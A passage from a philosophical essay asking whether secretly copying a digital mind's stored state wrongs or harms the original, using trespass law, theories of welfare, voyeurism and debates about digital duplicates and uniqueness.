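Ripstein's *Authority and Coercion* explains what is wrong with such intrusions by following Kant in treating freedom as independence from other people's choices. A slave with a kind master may have many options and still be unfree, because they all depend on the master's permission. To set her own purposes, a person needs means that only she may direct, such as her body and her belongings. Someone who uses them without her consent makes them serve a purpose she didn't choose. For this reason, Ripstein counts rummaging through a person's home as a violation of freedom. The napper likewise used a bed that was yours to control.

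The same account explains why fair competition wrongs nobody. Someone who lures away a shopkeeper's customers, an example from Ripstein's *As if it had never happened* (2007), takes nothing the shopkeeper had a right to control. The newly qualified lawyer who cost Mara 40,000 also used nothing of hers, but the intruder used her state to make his lawyer.

Courts have long protected land even against visitors who do no damage. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a collection of legal cases, includes *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), in which a man took surveyors onto another man's unfenced land and measured part of it without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this was not a trespass. The appeal court held that every unauthorized entry is a trespass and that the damage affects only how much the owner can recover.

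### Whether the harm principle survives the nap

Bird (2007), in *Harm versus sovereignty*, defends the harm principle by reading it as a limit on the state's reasons for interfering, rather than on the acts it may interfere with. On this reading, the state may not stop an act merely to protect the person doing it from himself, but it may stop the same act when necessary to prevent other harms.

A ban on harmless naps could pass this test, because banning even harmless trespass would probably prevent some harm. Edwards compares a world that bans all trespass with one that bans only harmful trespass. In the second world, more people would enter houses they believed to be empty, and some would be mistaken. Other people would spend money on locks or feel less at ease at home.

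Ripstein had already objected that defences of this sort explain why the law might punish the napper but not what he did to you, since they justify the ban by its benefits to other householders. Ripstein's rejoinder to Bird, *Legal moralism and the harm principle*, appeared in 2007. Legal moralism is the view that the state may forbid conduct just because it is immoral. The sovereignty principle is narrower, since it lets the state act only to protect people's independence from one another. Someone who secretly breaks a vow to himself may act badly, but he hasn't used anything that belongs to anybody else.

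Edwards defends a harm principle for the criminal law but accepts that the napper wrongs the householder. For Mara, that concession matters more than who won the debate. Someone who thinks that wrongs require harm has to say either that the napper did not wrong the householder, which is hard to believe, or that the wrong lay in the risk he took.

Edwards also describes how the risk of harm from other people's similar acts could make a harmless act wrong. An expert who speeds along an empty road endangers nobody, but novices often think they are experts, so there may be good reason to ban all speeding and good reason for the expert to obey. Thieves probably overrate their own security too, so a ban on all unauthorized copying might be worth having, and even the most careful intruder would then do wrong by breaking it. But this makes his offence depend on the carelessness of other copiers,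 whereas Mara's complaint is about what he did with her.

Later critics fault both principles. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, argues that the sovereignty principle explains cases that the harm principle struggles to explain but makes preventing harm depend on whether somebody's sovereignty is at stake. This is especially unattractive for beings without the capacity for sovereignty. A digital mind might be able to suffer but not to form plans, and its suffering would surely still matter. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) concludes that neither principle has priority and that the two complement each other. If so, Mara could have one complaint because the intruder used her state and another if somebody used it to harm her.

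### From the bed to the file

The argument for the stored file runs as follows:

1. Mara's state is hers to control.
2. The intruder copied it without her consent.
3. Copying someone's state is a way of using it.
4. Anyone who uses what is another person's to control, without that person's consent, wrongs that person, even if nothing is lost.
5. Therefore the intruder wronged Mara, even if nobody ever runs the file.

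The second premise is part of the story, and the nap supports the fourth. The other two need more defence. The break-in can distract from them, since breaking into a computer is a trespass against whoever owns or rents it, whatever the intruder does inside. To isolate the copying, suppose Mara invites a technician in to repair a cooling fault, and he copies her state while he is there. He had permission to be in the machine, so if he has wronged her, he has breached some right other than the right to keep people out of it.

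One possibility is that unauthorized copying infringes a right like the one people have against interference with their bodies, which can be infringed without harm. Douglas (2025), in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, gives the example of a doctor who infringes a patient's right, though perhaps with sufficient justification, by secretly injecting an effective vaccine that has no side effects. On Douglas's minimal account, someone trespasses on another person's body by touching it, or by significantly altering it other than through the person's own psychology, unless the person has waived or forfeited the right. Waving a hand near someone's arm so that the hairs quiver alters the body too little to count. Truthfully warning a man that a lion is loose may greatly raise his stress hormones, but this probably isn't a trespass either, because the change happens through his understanding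 of the warning.

If Mara's running process is her body, a technician who edits her memories trespasses on it. A technician who only reads her state may alter her no more than the waving hand alters the arm. If he has to pause her for an hour to get a clean reading, he alters her significantly and needs her consent. But then her complaint is about his method, and a machine that could read her without pausing her would remove it. The bodily right shows that a right can protect someone who loses nothing, but it doesn't seem to forbid copying as such.

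A right over who may use one's mind fits the stored file better. Mara's memories and legal training are among the means she uses to pursue her own purposes, and the file contains them all. Someone who takes the file, or searches it for a clause she once drafted, uses them for his own purpose. But this right can't amount to ownership. Once the copy is running, its training belongs to it, to use as it likes. If it needed Mara's permission for every use of those skills, it would depend on her goodwill, like the slave with the kind master.

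Mara might also have a right to decide whether another person with her memories comes to exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests considering a ban on attempts to simulate any living person without consent, which would protect such a right. Reproductive freedom is a partial comparison, but on Ripstein's reading, people who appeal to it are usually defending a woman's freedom to decide what happens in her body, and Mara's copy runs on somebody else's machine. The case for her right probably has to rest on the fact that the copy is a person who remembers her wedding and knows things she has told nobody. The right would give her a complaint if someone runs the file, but not if they only store it.

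| Right | Does storing the file breach it? | Does searching the file breach it? | Does running the file breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against bodily interference | Only if taking the file touches or significantly alters her | No | No |
| Over who may use one's mind | Yes, because taking the file uses her state | Yes | Yes, when someone starts the copy, but the copy's later use of its own skills does not |
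| To decide whether a person with one's memories comes to exist | No, though it makes a breach possible | No | Yes |

Mara could hold more than one of these rights. If nobody runs the file, her complaint depends mainly on the right to decide who may use her mind.

### Where the bed and the file differ

The napper keeps anyone else from using the spot where he sleeps, whereas the copier doesn't keep Mara from using anything. Some courts have based their decisions on a similar difference. *Property and Projection* discusses people who project pictures or slogans onto buildings without the owners' consent. In two cases, owners sued for trespass and nuisance, and both courts refused to help because light is intangible and the projections had done the property no economic harm. The article argues that property law should protect the owners.

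Occupation doesn't seem to make the nap wrong, though, since you were out and the napper kept you from nothing you wanted to do. If he had photographed your diary instead, you could still have written in it, but few people would think better of him. Ripstein's explanation covers both acts, because each uses something of yours for a purpose you don't share. An article in Prospect magazine proposes trespass as a model for wrongs involving personal data, so that the intrusion alone would be enough for a legal claim.

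The copier seems to continue wronging Mara for as long as he keeps the file, much as someone who napped uninvited in a stranger's house would by keeping the key. A defender might reply that he used Mara's state only while reading it and that the file is now his own, as a photograph belongs to the photographer, so the whole wrong happened on one night. But he has the file only because of what he did that night, and as long as he keeps it, he rather than Mara decides whether anyone will open it.

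A second difficulty is that people model and imitate one another all the time without asking permission. Mara's spouse can predict what she will order in a restaurant, a colleague does an unkind impression of her in court, and a former pupil drafts contracts exactly as she does. A right that forbade all this would be absurd. But these people rely on what Mara showed them, and they remember and imitate her with their own minds. The copier bypassed her choices about what to show and took the record from inside. Similarly, an apprentice who learns a locksmith's methods by watching him work does something very different from someone who breaks into his workshop to photograph his notes.

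This reply is weaker if someone can reproduce Mara's state without reading it from her. If an AI like the one Bostrom and Shulman imagined reconstructed her whole state from her published contracts and her conversation, she might have a complaint about privacy, but it would be difficult to say that anyone had taken her state. If someone then ran the reconstruction, a person with her memories, or near-perfect imitations of them, would exist without her agreement. Her right to decide whether such a person comes to exist would still apply, which is a reason not to rely only on her right over the use of her mind.

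The most serious doubt is whether a right has any point if it protects nothing Mara would miss. Ripstein holds that a person's decisions about her body and property settle what others may do with them simply because they are hers. Gardner replies in *Ripstein on Private Authority* that such authority still needs a justification, and he finds one in the whole system rather than the single decision. People often use their authority foolishly, as when someone in his early twenties gets a giant squid tattooed over his face, but a system that gives owners wide control may still lead to less waste and cruelty overall than the alternatives. Gardner adds that it is sometimes more important for people to act freely than to act wisely.

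A right over one's own state could have the same support. Digital minds would need to make backups, travel between machines and let technicians repair them, and they could do so with more confidence if nobody were allowed to keep a copy without asking. The right would then serve an interest that every such mind has, even if a particular breach did not set it back. Promises are likewise useful because people can rely on them, and the brother who went fishing broke his promise even though his sister lost nothing. If some other arrangement served digital minds better, the right would lose this support, as Gardner accepts for property.

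Ripstein could also answer that independence is itself an interest. But if every loss of control sets back an interest, the intruder has harmed Mara, and the stored file is no longer an example of a harmless wrong. Edwards notes that Feinberg's account already allows something close to this, since an unnoticed trespass on land can adversely affect the owner's interests. Whether or not setbacks that nobody feels count as harms, Mara would have a complaint without having lost money or suffered distress.

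### What consent would have to cover

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have worked out when it is permissible to make a digital duplicate, the partial kind of imitation that already exists. They propose five conditions:

- the person gives informed consent to the duplicate's creation and continuing use;
- the duplicate does at least some good that others could recognize;
- people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
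- someone takes appropriate steps to limit the risks;
- it does not stand in where the real person ought to be present, as when a spouse wants to talk about the day.

Under this principle, a duplicate that meets all of these conditions is permissible. Danaher and Nyholm do not say that every duplicate that fails one is impermissible, and they allow for exceptions such as research on people long dead. So the principle alone can't prove that the intruder wronged Mara. Their reasons for requiring consent are more useful here. They hold that people have a legitimate interest in controlling the copying of their own form and identity, and that consent also reduces the risk of fraud and misrepresentation.

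Danaher and Nyholm set a demanding standard for consent. The person has to know who is making the duplicate and for what purpose, and should be able to examine it and veto it before anyone else uses it. New uses need new consent, and the person can withdraw at any time. One objection is that this standard would forbid harmless private fun. If a man may throw darts at a picture of his boss, the objection goes, he should also be allowed to make a chatbot of her to shout at. Danaher and Nyholm answer that the chatbot requires much more of her personal data, and that such things rarely stay private. They also think recreating how a person functions is different in kind from using her picture.

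That reasoning applies even more strongly to Mara, whose file contains everything she remembers. The requirement to specify the purpose also applies, and the employee who runs a client's backup too early fails to meet it. Openness with third parties also matters for a full copy, because a client or a bank could easily mistake it for her.

Other parts of the principle need changing because a full copy, unlike a duplicate, is somebody rather than a tool. Benefits to others can't justify making a copy whose own life will be miserable. Mara's consent would not be enough either, since the copy will have its own view of how people treat it. Danaher and Nyholm consider "kill" switches as a possible way to control risk, and they let the original withdraw consent after the duplicate is in use. Applied to a running copy, either measure could mean ending a life at the original's request.

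### What Mara could ask for

Suppose Mara discovers that the intruder has kept her file for a year without opening it. Ripstein argues that a remedy should make it as if the wrong had never happened, in the sense of restoring the means to which the victim had a right. When a stranger has napped in someone's bed, this has to be partly a legal fiction, because the nap has already happened. Keeping an unrun file can be more fully undone. If the intruder deletes every copy, Mara again has sole possession of her state, and the deletion harms nobody because the file has no experiences. She may reasonably ask for proof that no copies remain, since files are easy to duplicate. If he had searched the file, he would still know what he found after deleting it.

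She could also ask the intruder for an apology. It would restore nothing, but by apologizing he would acknowledge that her state was hers to control, which he denied by copying it. If the wrong was secret and harmless, he has to tell her about it in order to apologize, and the news may distress her when the copying had not. He might do better to delete the file first, so that he can at least tell her it is gone.

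Payment is harder to calculate. If Mara lost nothing, compensation for loss is zero. But some legal remedies are based on the wrongdoer's gain, and Ripstein notes that a victim can choose these when the gain exceeds the loss. If the intruder sold the unopened file to a collector for 20,000, Mara could claim the 20,000. Another measure is the market price of permission. Suppose other minds charge collectors 5,000 for a sealed file. Making the intruder pay Mara 5,000 would leave him with a profit of 15,000 and treat him as a customer who paid late, although she had never offered to sell. Parchomovsky and Stein (2009), in *Reconceptualizing Trespass*, would restrict market-value compensation for trespass to exceptional cases, such as trespass by necessity, unless the owner asks for it.

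If the intruder earned nothing either, a court could award nominal damages, perhaps a single dollar. Serious observers have scoffed at the idea that a dollar vindicates anyone, but Blanchard (2022), in *Nominal Damages as Vindication*, argues that the value lies in the lawsuit, because a court's finding gives other people reliable information about the parties' reputations. For Mara, a public finding that a technician copies his clients might be worth far more than the dollar, and it would warn other minds considering hiring him.

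Once someone runs the file, deletion is no longer a simple remedy. Stopping the copy and erasing its state would end a mind that has its own interests, has wronged nobody and did not ask to be started. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says there is a case for giving digital people rights against interference, including rights to hold property and to sue, though it warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over. A copy with such rights could assert them against Mara as well as the intruder. She could still demand his profits and insist that he make no more copies. She might also want him to destroy the file he stole, but the copy may want to keep it as a backup, since it now records the copy's past as well as hers.

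## Whether a copy that is never discovered harms the original

Copying Mara can affect her even if she never finds out about it. Suppose the intruder runs the file, gets her bank password from the copy and takes 200 a month from her savings. Mara blames bank charges for the missing money and, because she has less to spend, gives up a holiday she would have enjoyed. Any plausible theory of welfare counts this as harm, although she never learns its cause.

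The saying is worth arguing about only when the copying has no effect on the victim. Suppose the intruder runs the file on a distant machine that is cut off from the rest of the world. For as long as Mara runs, her fees, friendships and moods are exactly what they would have been if he had never copied her. Whether this isolated copy harms her depends on what makes a life go well or badly for the person living it.

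### Three theories of welfare

Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sorts theories of well-being into three kinds. One of them, hedonism, holds that only the quality of a person's experiences matters to how well their life goes. Mara's experiences are the same with or without the isolated copy, so on this theory the copy does not harm her.

Desire theories hold that a life goes better the more it fulfils the person's desires. All that fulfilment requires is that what she wants is actually so, whether or not she hears about it. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends a simple version that counts every desire:

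value of a life = (total intensity of fulfilled desires) − (total intensity of frustrated desires)

Suppose Mara's desire that nobody copy her has an intensity of 40, and her other desires contribute 500. Her life scores 540 if nobody copies her and 460 if somebody does. The harm is 80, twice the intensity of the desire, because the frustrated desire subtracts 40 instead of adding 40. The units are arbitrary, but the example shows that the harm depends on how much she minds being copied, so a mind that doesn't care about it loses nothing.

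In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit objects to counting every desire. He imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting her to recover. She does, but he never hears of it. The simple theory implies that her recovery makes his life go better, which he finds implausible. Lukas accepts the implication, adding that what is good for Parfit is the cure together with his wanting it, not the cure alone. On that view, the isolated copy harms Mara, but so does a flood on the other side of the world if she would rather it hadn't happened.

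Parfit prefers the Success Theory, on which only desires about one's own life affect how well it goes. A desire not to be deceived qualifies, so deception is bad for someone who has that desire even if she never finds out. It is less clear whether Mara's desire qualifies. The isolated copy may change her only in the sense Parfit calls a "Cambridge change", in which nothing happens to a thing except that new statements become true of it. For example, when Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut. But Parfit also describes an exile who wanted to be a good parent and never learns that his children's lives go badly, partly because of how he raised them. Nothing happens to the exile either, yet this is bad for him on the Success Theory.

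Whether the copy harms Mara depends largely on what exactly she wants. If she wants no other mind to have her memories, a mind that acquired them by coincidence in another galaxy would frustrate her desire, and that seems as remote from her life as the stranger's recovery. If she wants nobody to take and use a record of her without asking, her desire concerns how other people treat her, as the desire not to be deceived does. A Success Theorist can then say that the intruder harmed her through what he did to get and use the file, but that the copy's existence adds nothing to the harm.

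Heathwood (2020) questions Parfit's restriction in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. He points out that many people want their team to win as strongly as they want things for themselves. A win seems good for them, though the desire isn't about their own lives. Feinberg would presumably disagree, since he thought a football fan with no money on the match has no stake in it. According to Heathwood, no solution to the problem of remote desires is generally accepted.

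Parfit's third kind of theory, the objective list theory, holds that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The bad things might include betrayal, manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. Copying isn't on Parfit's list, and it only sometimes involves betrayal. A technician whom Mara trusted would betray her by copying her, but a burglar she had never met would not. A list theorist could add "losing control of one's own state", which would make copying bad even for a mind that doesn't care about being copied. But the theorist would need a reason to add it other than the belief that copying is bad for people, since that is the point in dispute.

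### Betrayal behind one's back

The best-known argument that hidden events can be bad for someone is in Nagel's *Death* (1970). Nagel considers a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him, while treating him politely to his face. He thinks this is a misfortune for the man even if he never finds out, and rejects the view that nothing is bad for people unless they suffer from it. He argues that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, and that it would be bad without the discovery. Nagel concludes that much of what is good or bad for someone depends on their relations to other people and events rather than on their condition at any moment.

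Mara would probably be upset to learn of the isolated copy, but it doesn't follow that the copy had already harmed her. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* explains such distress differently, using the case of a woman who learns that a stranger in a remote country once saw nude photographs taken of her in secret. The photographs no longer exist, and the viewing did her no practical harm. Her distress is a harm, but it may have no rational basis, like nightmares after a horror film. Mara's distress could also be rational without being a response to harm. People, like the sister whose brother went fishing, are reasonably upset to learn that someone has wronged them. Nagel's argument may therefore show that Mara's distress is a response to something bad, but not that the copy had reduced her welfare.

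Mara also differs from Nagel's man, who thinks he has friends but doesn't. In a similar example of hidden harm from Feinberg, which Lukas quotes, somebody spreads lies about a person among people whose good opinion he values, and he loses his good reputation without ever hearing of the lies. Mara's spouse does love her and her clients do respect her. She is wrong only in thinking that nobody else has her memories. If her spouse had arranged the copying, her position would be much closer to that of Nagel's man.

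*Confusing Welfare and Happiness* (2009), a blog post, suggests a test that doesn't depend on discovery. You and those who care about you have reason to hope that people don't mock you, even if they would do it so subtly that you'd never notice. Mara's spouse, thinking only of her, would surely hope that there is no isolated copy. But much of that hope is about what the copy might lead to. If the spouse knew, like the all-knowing guardian in Rowe's argument about risk, that the copy would lead to nothing, the remaining hope might be only that nobody had wronged Mara by treating her with contempt.

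### The experience requirement

Hedonists can support their verdict with a more general principle. The experience requirement, as Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, states it, is the claim that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. She needn't know the cause, so Mara's lost holiday counts. The isolated copy does not. Many people feel that an event which never alters a person's experience doesn't touch her in the way that a harm must. For those who lack this intuition, Bramble offers an argument:

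1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so after her death.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm a person after her death.
3. Therefore nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences.

In support of the second premise, Bramble mentions artists such as Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who were lonely and ill, despaired of recognition, and became enormously famous after they died. If posthumous fame could benefit them, their lives were much less unfortunate than we thought, which seems false. Bramble concedes that posthumous benefits might exist but always be slight, though he can't think of a principled reason why they should be. The first premise challenges anyone who denies the requirement to explain why welfare should stop when experience ends if it doesn't depend on experience.

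Parfit accepts much the same link between hidden events and posthumous ones, but reasons in the other direction. If it is bad for the exile that his children fail while he is alive and unaware of it, it is equally bad if they fail after his death, because death only guarantees that he will never know. So the two agree that either both kinds of event can harm a person or neither can, but disagree about which intuition to give up.

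Suppose the intruder keeps Mara's file, and somebody first runs it a century after she has stopped for good. Anyone who thinks this can't harm her, but that the isolated copy can, has to explain why it matters that she is still running in the second case. Her still having a state to protect doesn't explain it, since the file records the same night in both cases.

The requirement is hard to accept, however. Theunissen points out that, on the version the philosopher Richard Kraut defends, whether your friends actually care for you makes no difference in itself to the quality of your life. Many people resist this because of a thought experiment about a deceived businessman. He lives happily, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when in fact they all despise him. Most people judge that his life would be better if the love and respect were real. *Has the deceived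 businessman been deceiving philosophers?* argues that two structural problems with the thought experiment make it unreliable evidence about welfare. But even someone who trusts the thought experiment needn't conclude that the isolated copy harms Mara. The businessman lacks nearly everything he thinks he has, and a theory could count that as a harm without counting every hidden fact about a person as one.

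### Perfect voyeurism

Undetected voyeurism raises a similar problem. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Gerald Foos spied on guests at his Colorado motel through vents in the ceilings. He called this harmless because the guests didn't know about it. Boonin (2017) argues that what people don't know can hurt them, and that undetected voyeurism is not harmless.

Doyle (2009), in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, takes nearly the opposite position. He holds that there is nothing wrong with perfect voyeurism, which is covert watching or listening that nobody ever discovers or publicizes. He argues that attempts by Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor to show that it is wrong all fail. But he thinks voyeurism can do grave harm once somebody detects or publicizes it, and that to that extent it deserves severe punishment. He also acknowledges a stubborn intuition that even perfect voyeurism is wrong.

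Green (2018), in *To See and Be Seen*, agrees with Doyle that a voyeur who tells nobody, keeps no record and commits no further offence does no harm. But Green thinks the voyeur still wrongs the person he watches. Suppose a woman's doctor secretly watches her undress through her window. He learns nothing, because he already knows what her body looks like, but he still invades her privacy. He also uses her for his own gratification without her consent, and intrudes on her personal space in a way that Green likens to trespass. Green also cites the philosopher John Draeger, who focuses on the disrespect that voyeurism shows to others.

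These reasons don't all apply equally well to copying. The example of the doctor suggests that an intruder who searches Mara's file can't excuse himself by saying he found nothing new. But if he never opens the file, nobody has watched her, and the comparison with a prying gaze fails. The complaint about using someone without her consent applies better, since an intruder uses her if he hires out her copy or merely adds her file to a collection. This complaint supports the same sort of right as Ripstein's story of the stranger's nap. So does the complaint about disrespect, because the intruder ignored her wishes on a matter that was hers to decide. These are reasons to think he wronged her, but they don't settle whether he also made her life worse.

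In an essay in The Point, Lowry Pressly argues that being watched can harm you even if the watcher never acts on what she sees. Suppose a bored hacker on the other side of the world monitors your computer and discovers your secret interest in graffiti. In Pressly's view, who you are depends partly on how others see you, and while your interest stays hidden, you could still be someone who never had it. Once the hacker knows, you lose that possibility, if only with her.

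It is hard to see why losing this possibility should matter to a person. Other people's opinions shape her mainly by affecting how they treat her and what they say, and a hacker who never acts doesn't treat her differently or say anything. The argument is weaker still for the isolated copy. If the intruder never searches the file or questions the copy, the only other one who knows Mara's secrets is the copy, which remembers them as its own and didn't learn them by spying on her.

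Unauthorized copying would also be harder to keep secret forever than voyeurism. A voyeur only has to tell no one, but a running copy is a person who will want to know why she can't go home. To keep the copying hidden, the intruder has to confine her, deceive her or persuade her to stay silent for as long as she runs, and the first two are grave wrongs to her.

A copier who says that Mara will never know is usually only predicting it, and the risk of discovery also grows with time. Foos's secret became public in 2016, when the journalist Gay Talese wrote about the motel in *The New Yorker*, and Green suspects that surviving guests who read the article may have felt intense distress and humiliation. Hanson expects uploads who can afford backups to be almost immortal, so their secrets would have a very long time to come out. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent a year, the chance that the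 copying stays secret for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Over five centuries it is below 1 per cent.

### Copying that leaves no trace

A digital mind that searched for evidence of having been copied might find some, but finding none wouldn't prove that nobody had copied it. Someone could read its state without altering it, so it would have no memory of being copied, and whoever controls the machine it runs on could falsify the access records.

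This uncertainty matters on one further theory of welfare. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023) argues that a fulfilled desire benefits a person only if she is aware that it is fulfilled. A false belief doesn't count, because nobody can be aware of something that isn't so. Mara can know that nobody has copied her without being able to prove it, just as people can know that no stranger napped in their beds this afternoon. But if silent copying is common, she probably doesn't know it, and so misses the benefit even if nobody has copied her. If copying is rare, she does know it, until someone copies her. Her belief then becomes false, and she loses the benefit without feeling any different. This theory therefore has the odd implication that secret copying harms its victim more where it is rare than where it is common.

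Fear and the burden of precautions are ordinary harms, as they were when Mara discovered a theft, but a mind can suffer them even if nobody has ever copied it. Hanson expects uploads to be "somewhat paranoid about security". They may prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if anyone breaks in, and without strong encryption they may avoid travelling by transmitting their state. An upload who lives this way gives up a cheap way to travel and runs some risk of being destroyed by accident.

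Mara's fear comes from the thefts that people hear about, not from the intruder who made the isolated copy. She would have been just as afraid if he had never made it, because nothing she knows depends on him. In Green's example of the same effect, a woman who learns that a voyeur has been looking into nearby houses may keep her blinds down and trust her neighbours less.

Suppose 10,000 minds hear about twenty thefts and each spends 500 on protection, a total of 5 million. The twenty thieves together clearly caused this expense. But if nineteen thefts would have frightened people just as much, the counterfactual formula implies that no single thief caused any of it. Hanna's suggestion about preemption, that an event can be harmful as part of a group of events that together do the damage, seems to handle this case better.

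It is less clear whether Mara has a complaint against those thieves. They owed their victims a duty not to copy them, but she was not a victim. Her position resembles that of the musicians who lost their fees when a driver injured their cellist. She may have a better complaint against the company that runs her machine. If it promised to keep her secure, and could install an access log that even its own staff cannot alter for 50 per mind, it owes her an explanation for leaving her to spend 500 and still worry.

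## Loss of uniqueness and of a distinct social identity

Once Mara is copied, she is no longer the only person with her memories and character, even if she never learns of the copy. If being unique in this way is good for a person, she has lost something good, even if her marriage, job and savings are unaffected. Philosophers have debated this mostly for digital duplicates, the partial imitations of a person that people can already make.

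### The scarcity debate

*Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2024) examines the idea that a person's scarcity adds to the value of their life, or of the choices and events within it. People are scarce because they live for a limited time, can be in only one place at once, and exist in only one version. Danaher and Nyholm find support for this idea among critics of AI. For example, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Andreas Theodorou have argued that destroying an AI tool matters less than killing a human because no unique perspective is lost. If scarcity does add value, a chatbot that imitates someone well might reduce that value.

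Danaher and Nyholm find the worry somewhat plausible at first, but they distinguish two kinds of scarcity. Instrumental scarcity is a person's inability to serve many ends at once, or to serve them indefinitely. A chatbot that answers routine questions in a lawyer's style reduces her instrumental scarcity, which may make her more useful, or less useful if there are too many such chatbots. Intrinsic scarcity means that her identity and experiences are her own and nobody can transfer them to someone else. They give the example of an identical conjoined twin with a separate brain, who might see and do many of the same things as you but could not replace you if you died. They conclude that duplicates do not reduce intrinsic scarcity and may even increase it. They also mention the opposite view, that scarcity is a tragedy because it limits how much value a person can have.

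Lundgren (2024) replies in *There is No Scarcity Problem* that nothing supports the claim that duplicates make people less valuable. Lundgren adds that, if true, the claim would be one of the most important insights in the ethics of technology, because duplication is so simple. It is easy to mistake price for value here, since scarcity raises the price of a first edition without making it a better book.

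In *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, a reply to Lundgren and other critics, Nyholm (2024) describes the original question as how duplication "might be seen as affecting" people's value as unique individuals and as scarce resources. This is weaker than claiming that duplication makes people less valuable, and the original paper had already called the role of scarcity disputable. The two sides may therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

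Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, add that people can maintain only so many relationships, and only so many deep ones. A duplicate can increase the total number, as when an influencer's followers chat with an imitation of the influencer. It can't directly deepen a friendship, because the most valuable relationships require both partners to experience them. If a chatbot talks to my friend on my behalf, I am not sharing anything with her, and the chatbot can't return her affection.

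In *Digital Duplicates and Collective Scarcity*, Lange applies the idea to groups. A duplicate might fill in for an absent board member, but Lange thinks relying on duplicates would erode the trust and shared purpose that make a group worth belonging to. Duplicates might also misrepresent the experiences that hold cultural communities together.

### How much of the reassurance survives a full copy

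Much of this reassurance depends on the duplicate lacking something the original has, but Mara's copy is complete and conscious. Danaher and Nyholm rely on the idea that complete duplication of a person is effectively impossible. Voinea and colleagues agree that, on various plausible views, intrinsic scarcity is safe because the duplicate would not have the person's "seat of consciousness".

Part of the reassurance still holds, because the copy's headaches are not Mara's, just as a conjoined twin's are not yours, and each still has her own point of view. Voinea and colleagues observe that Danaher and Nyholm sometimes describe intrinsic scarcity as having such a point of view and sometimes as being the only one of oneself. The difference hardly matters when the duplicate is a chatbot, which threatens neither. Mara keeps her own point of view but is no longer the only person of exactly her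 kind. Hearing that the copy is somebody else may not comfort her much, because she objects to the existence of another person so like her.

The reassurance about relationships mostly fails, because if Eve spends an evening with a full copy of her friend, she is with someone who is fond of her and remembers their holidays. Lange's worry about groups also changes. A committee of five that includes Mara and her copy has five members who can trust one another, but perhaps only four independent opinions.

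The copy lacks Mara's history, at least if Mara alone is the earlier person. Sweeney (2025) argues in *Persons, Unique Value and Avatars* that people are irreplaceable because they were present at particular events. If Beatrice touches Axel's hand, a replica of her made later may remember doing so, but it wasn't there. This would give Mara's old friends a reason to distinguish her from the copy, but Sweeney thinks the reason depends on people continuing to value such histories. An office may stop keeping track of an original document if copies are good enough for every purpose, and people who are used to duplicates might come to treat one another the same way.

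A full copy is also unlikely to make the original seem more special. A painting may seem more special beside posters of it because the posters are worse, but Mara's copy isn't worse than Mara at anything, at least at first.

### Whether exact doubles make a life less valuable

In *The Value of a Life*, McGinn argues that having exact duplicates makes a life less valuable. Suppose a million people scattered across the universe can do, feel and think whatever you can. If you died, one of them could take your place and, with suitable arrangements, even your spouse wouldn't notice. McGinn compares this with two species of bird that evolve separately until nobody can tell them apart. The extinction of one would be less bad than the extinction of a species unlike any other. McGinn thinks your life would be less valuable even to you, because you would have to admit that you contribute nothing unique.

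The bird example shows at most that the world loses less when one of many similar birds dies. The bird itself loses just as much, however many others like it exist. Likewise, Mara loses her whole future if she dies, even if a copy survives her. McGinn accepts that you may still not want to die, but says you will value your life less if you have duplicates. That would follow only if people valued their lives mainly for what they add to the world, which few people do.

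To test the claim, suppose a machine is failing and a technician has time to save only one of two minds, Mara or a stranger whom nobody has copied. If McGinn is right, the technician has a reason to save the stranger. An intruder would then have lowered Mara's priority for rescue by stealing her file, which seems unjust. *Individuality as Difference* (Kahane, 2024) quotes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's remark that the moral value of individuals would not diminish "in the slightest even if they were all exactly the same". On that view, the technician should toss a coin. The world might lose less if Mara died, since her copy would still have her legal knowledge, but hospitals don't usually let patients die because other people share their skills.

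Kahane accepts that duplicates have the same rights as anyone else, but thinks that being different from others is part of what makes a life good for the person living it. The argument begins with the "Identicals", a population of people with the same personalities, the same pasts and even the same thoughts at the same moment. Natural processes, not copying, made them alike. They choose freely, enjoy themselves, get what they want and achieve a great deal, so their lives go very well on the usual theories of welfare. Kahane thinks that each life still lacks something, and that we would understand at once if an Identical tried to be different, even at some sacrifice. They lack difference from others rather than rarity, since the last human on Earth would be extremely rare but would have nobody to be different from.

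This example gives objective list theorists a non-circular reason to count copying as bad for people, since nobody copied the Identicals. A hedonist will still reply that our horror at the scene isn't evidence that the people in it are missing anything.

Even if Kahane is right, a single copy may do its original very little harm. Kahane suggests comparing a person with each other person, counting only differences that bear on something valuable, and adding up the results. If Mara lives among 10,000 other minds and scores 1 against each, her total is 10,000, and a copy that scores 0 doesn't change it. Kahane finds this too mild, because most people would be disturbed to discover that they had a double, and proposes giving extreme similarity a negative score. If each copy scores −50, one copy reduces Mara's total to 9,950, and 200 copies reduce it to zero. These figures are invented, but they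 illustrate why the millions of pirated copies that Hanson feared could do much more than a single stolen copy to make Mara one of a crowd.

Time also helps make the original distinct again, since the copy lives a different life and may take up different causes and become a different sort of lawyer. Kahane would count these differences, but not trivial ones such as the colour of someone's socks. Kahane adds that having a double might even make a person stand out more in a society where doubles are unusual.

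### Surviving as the only one

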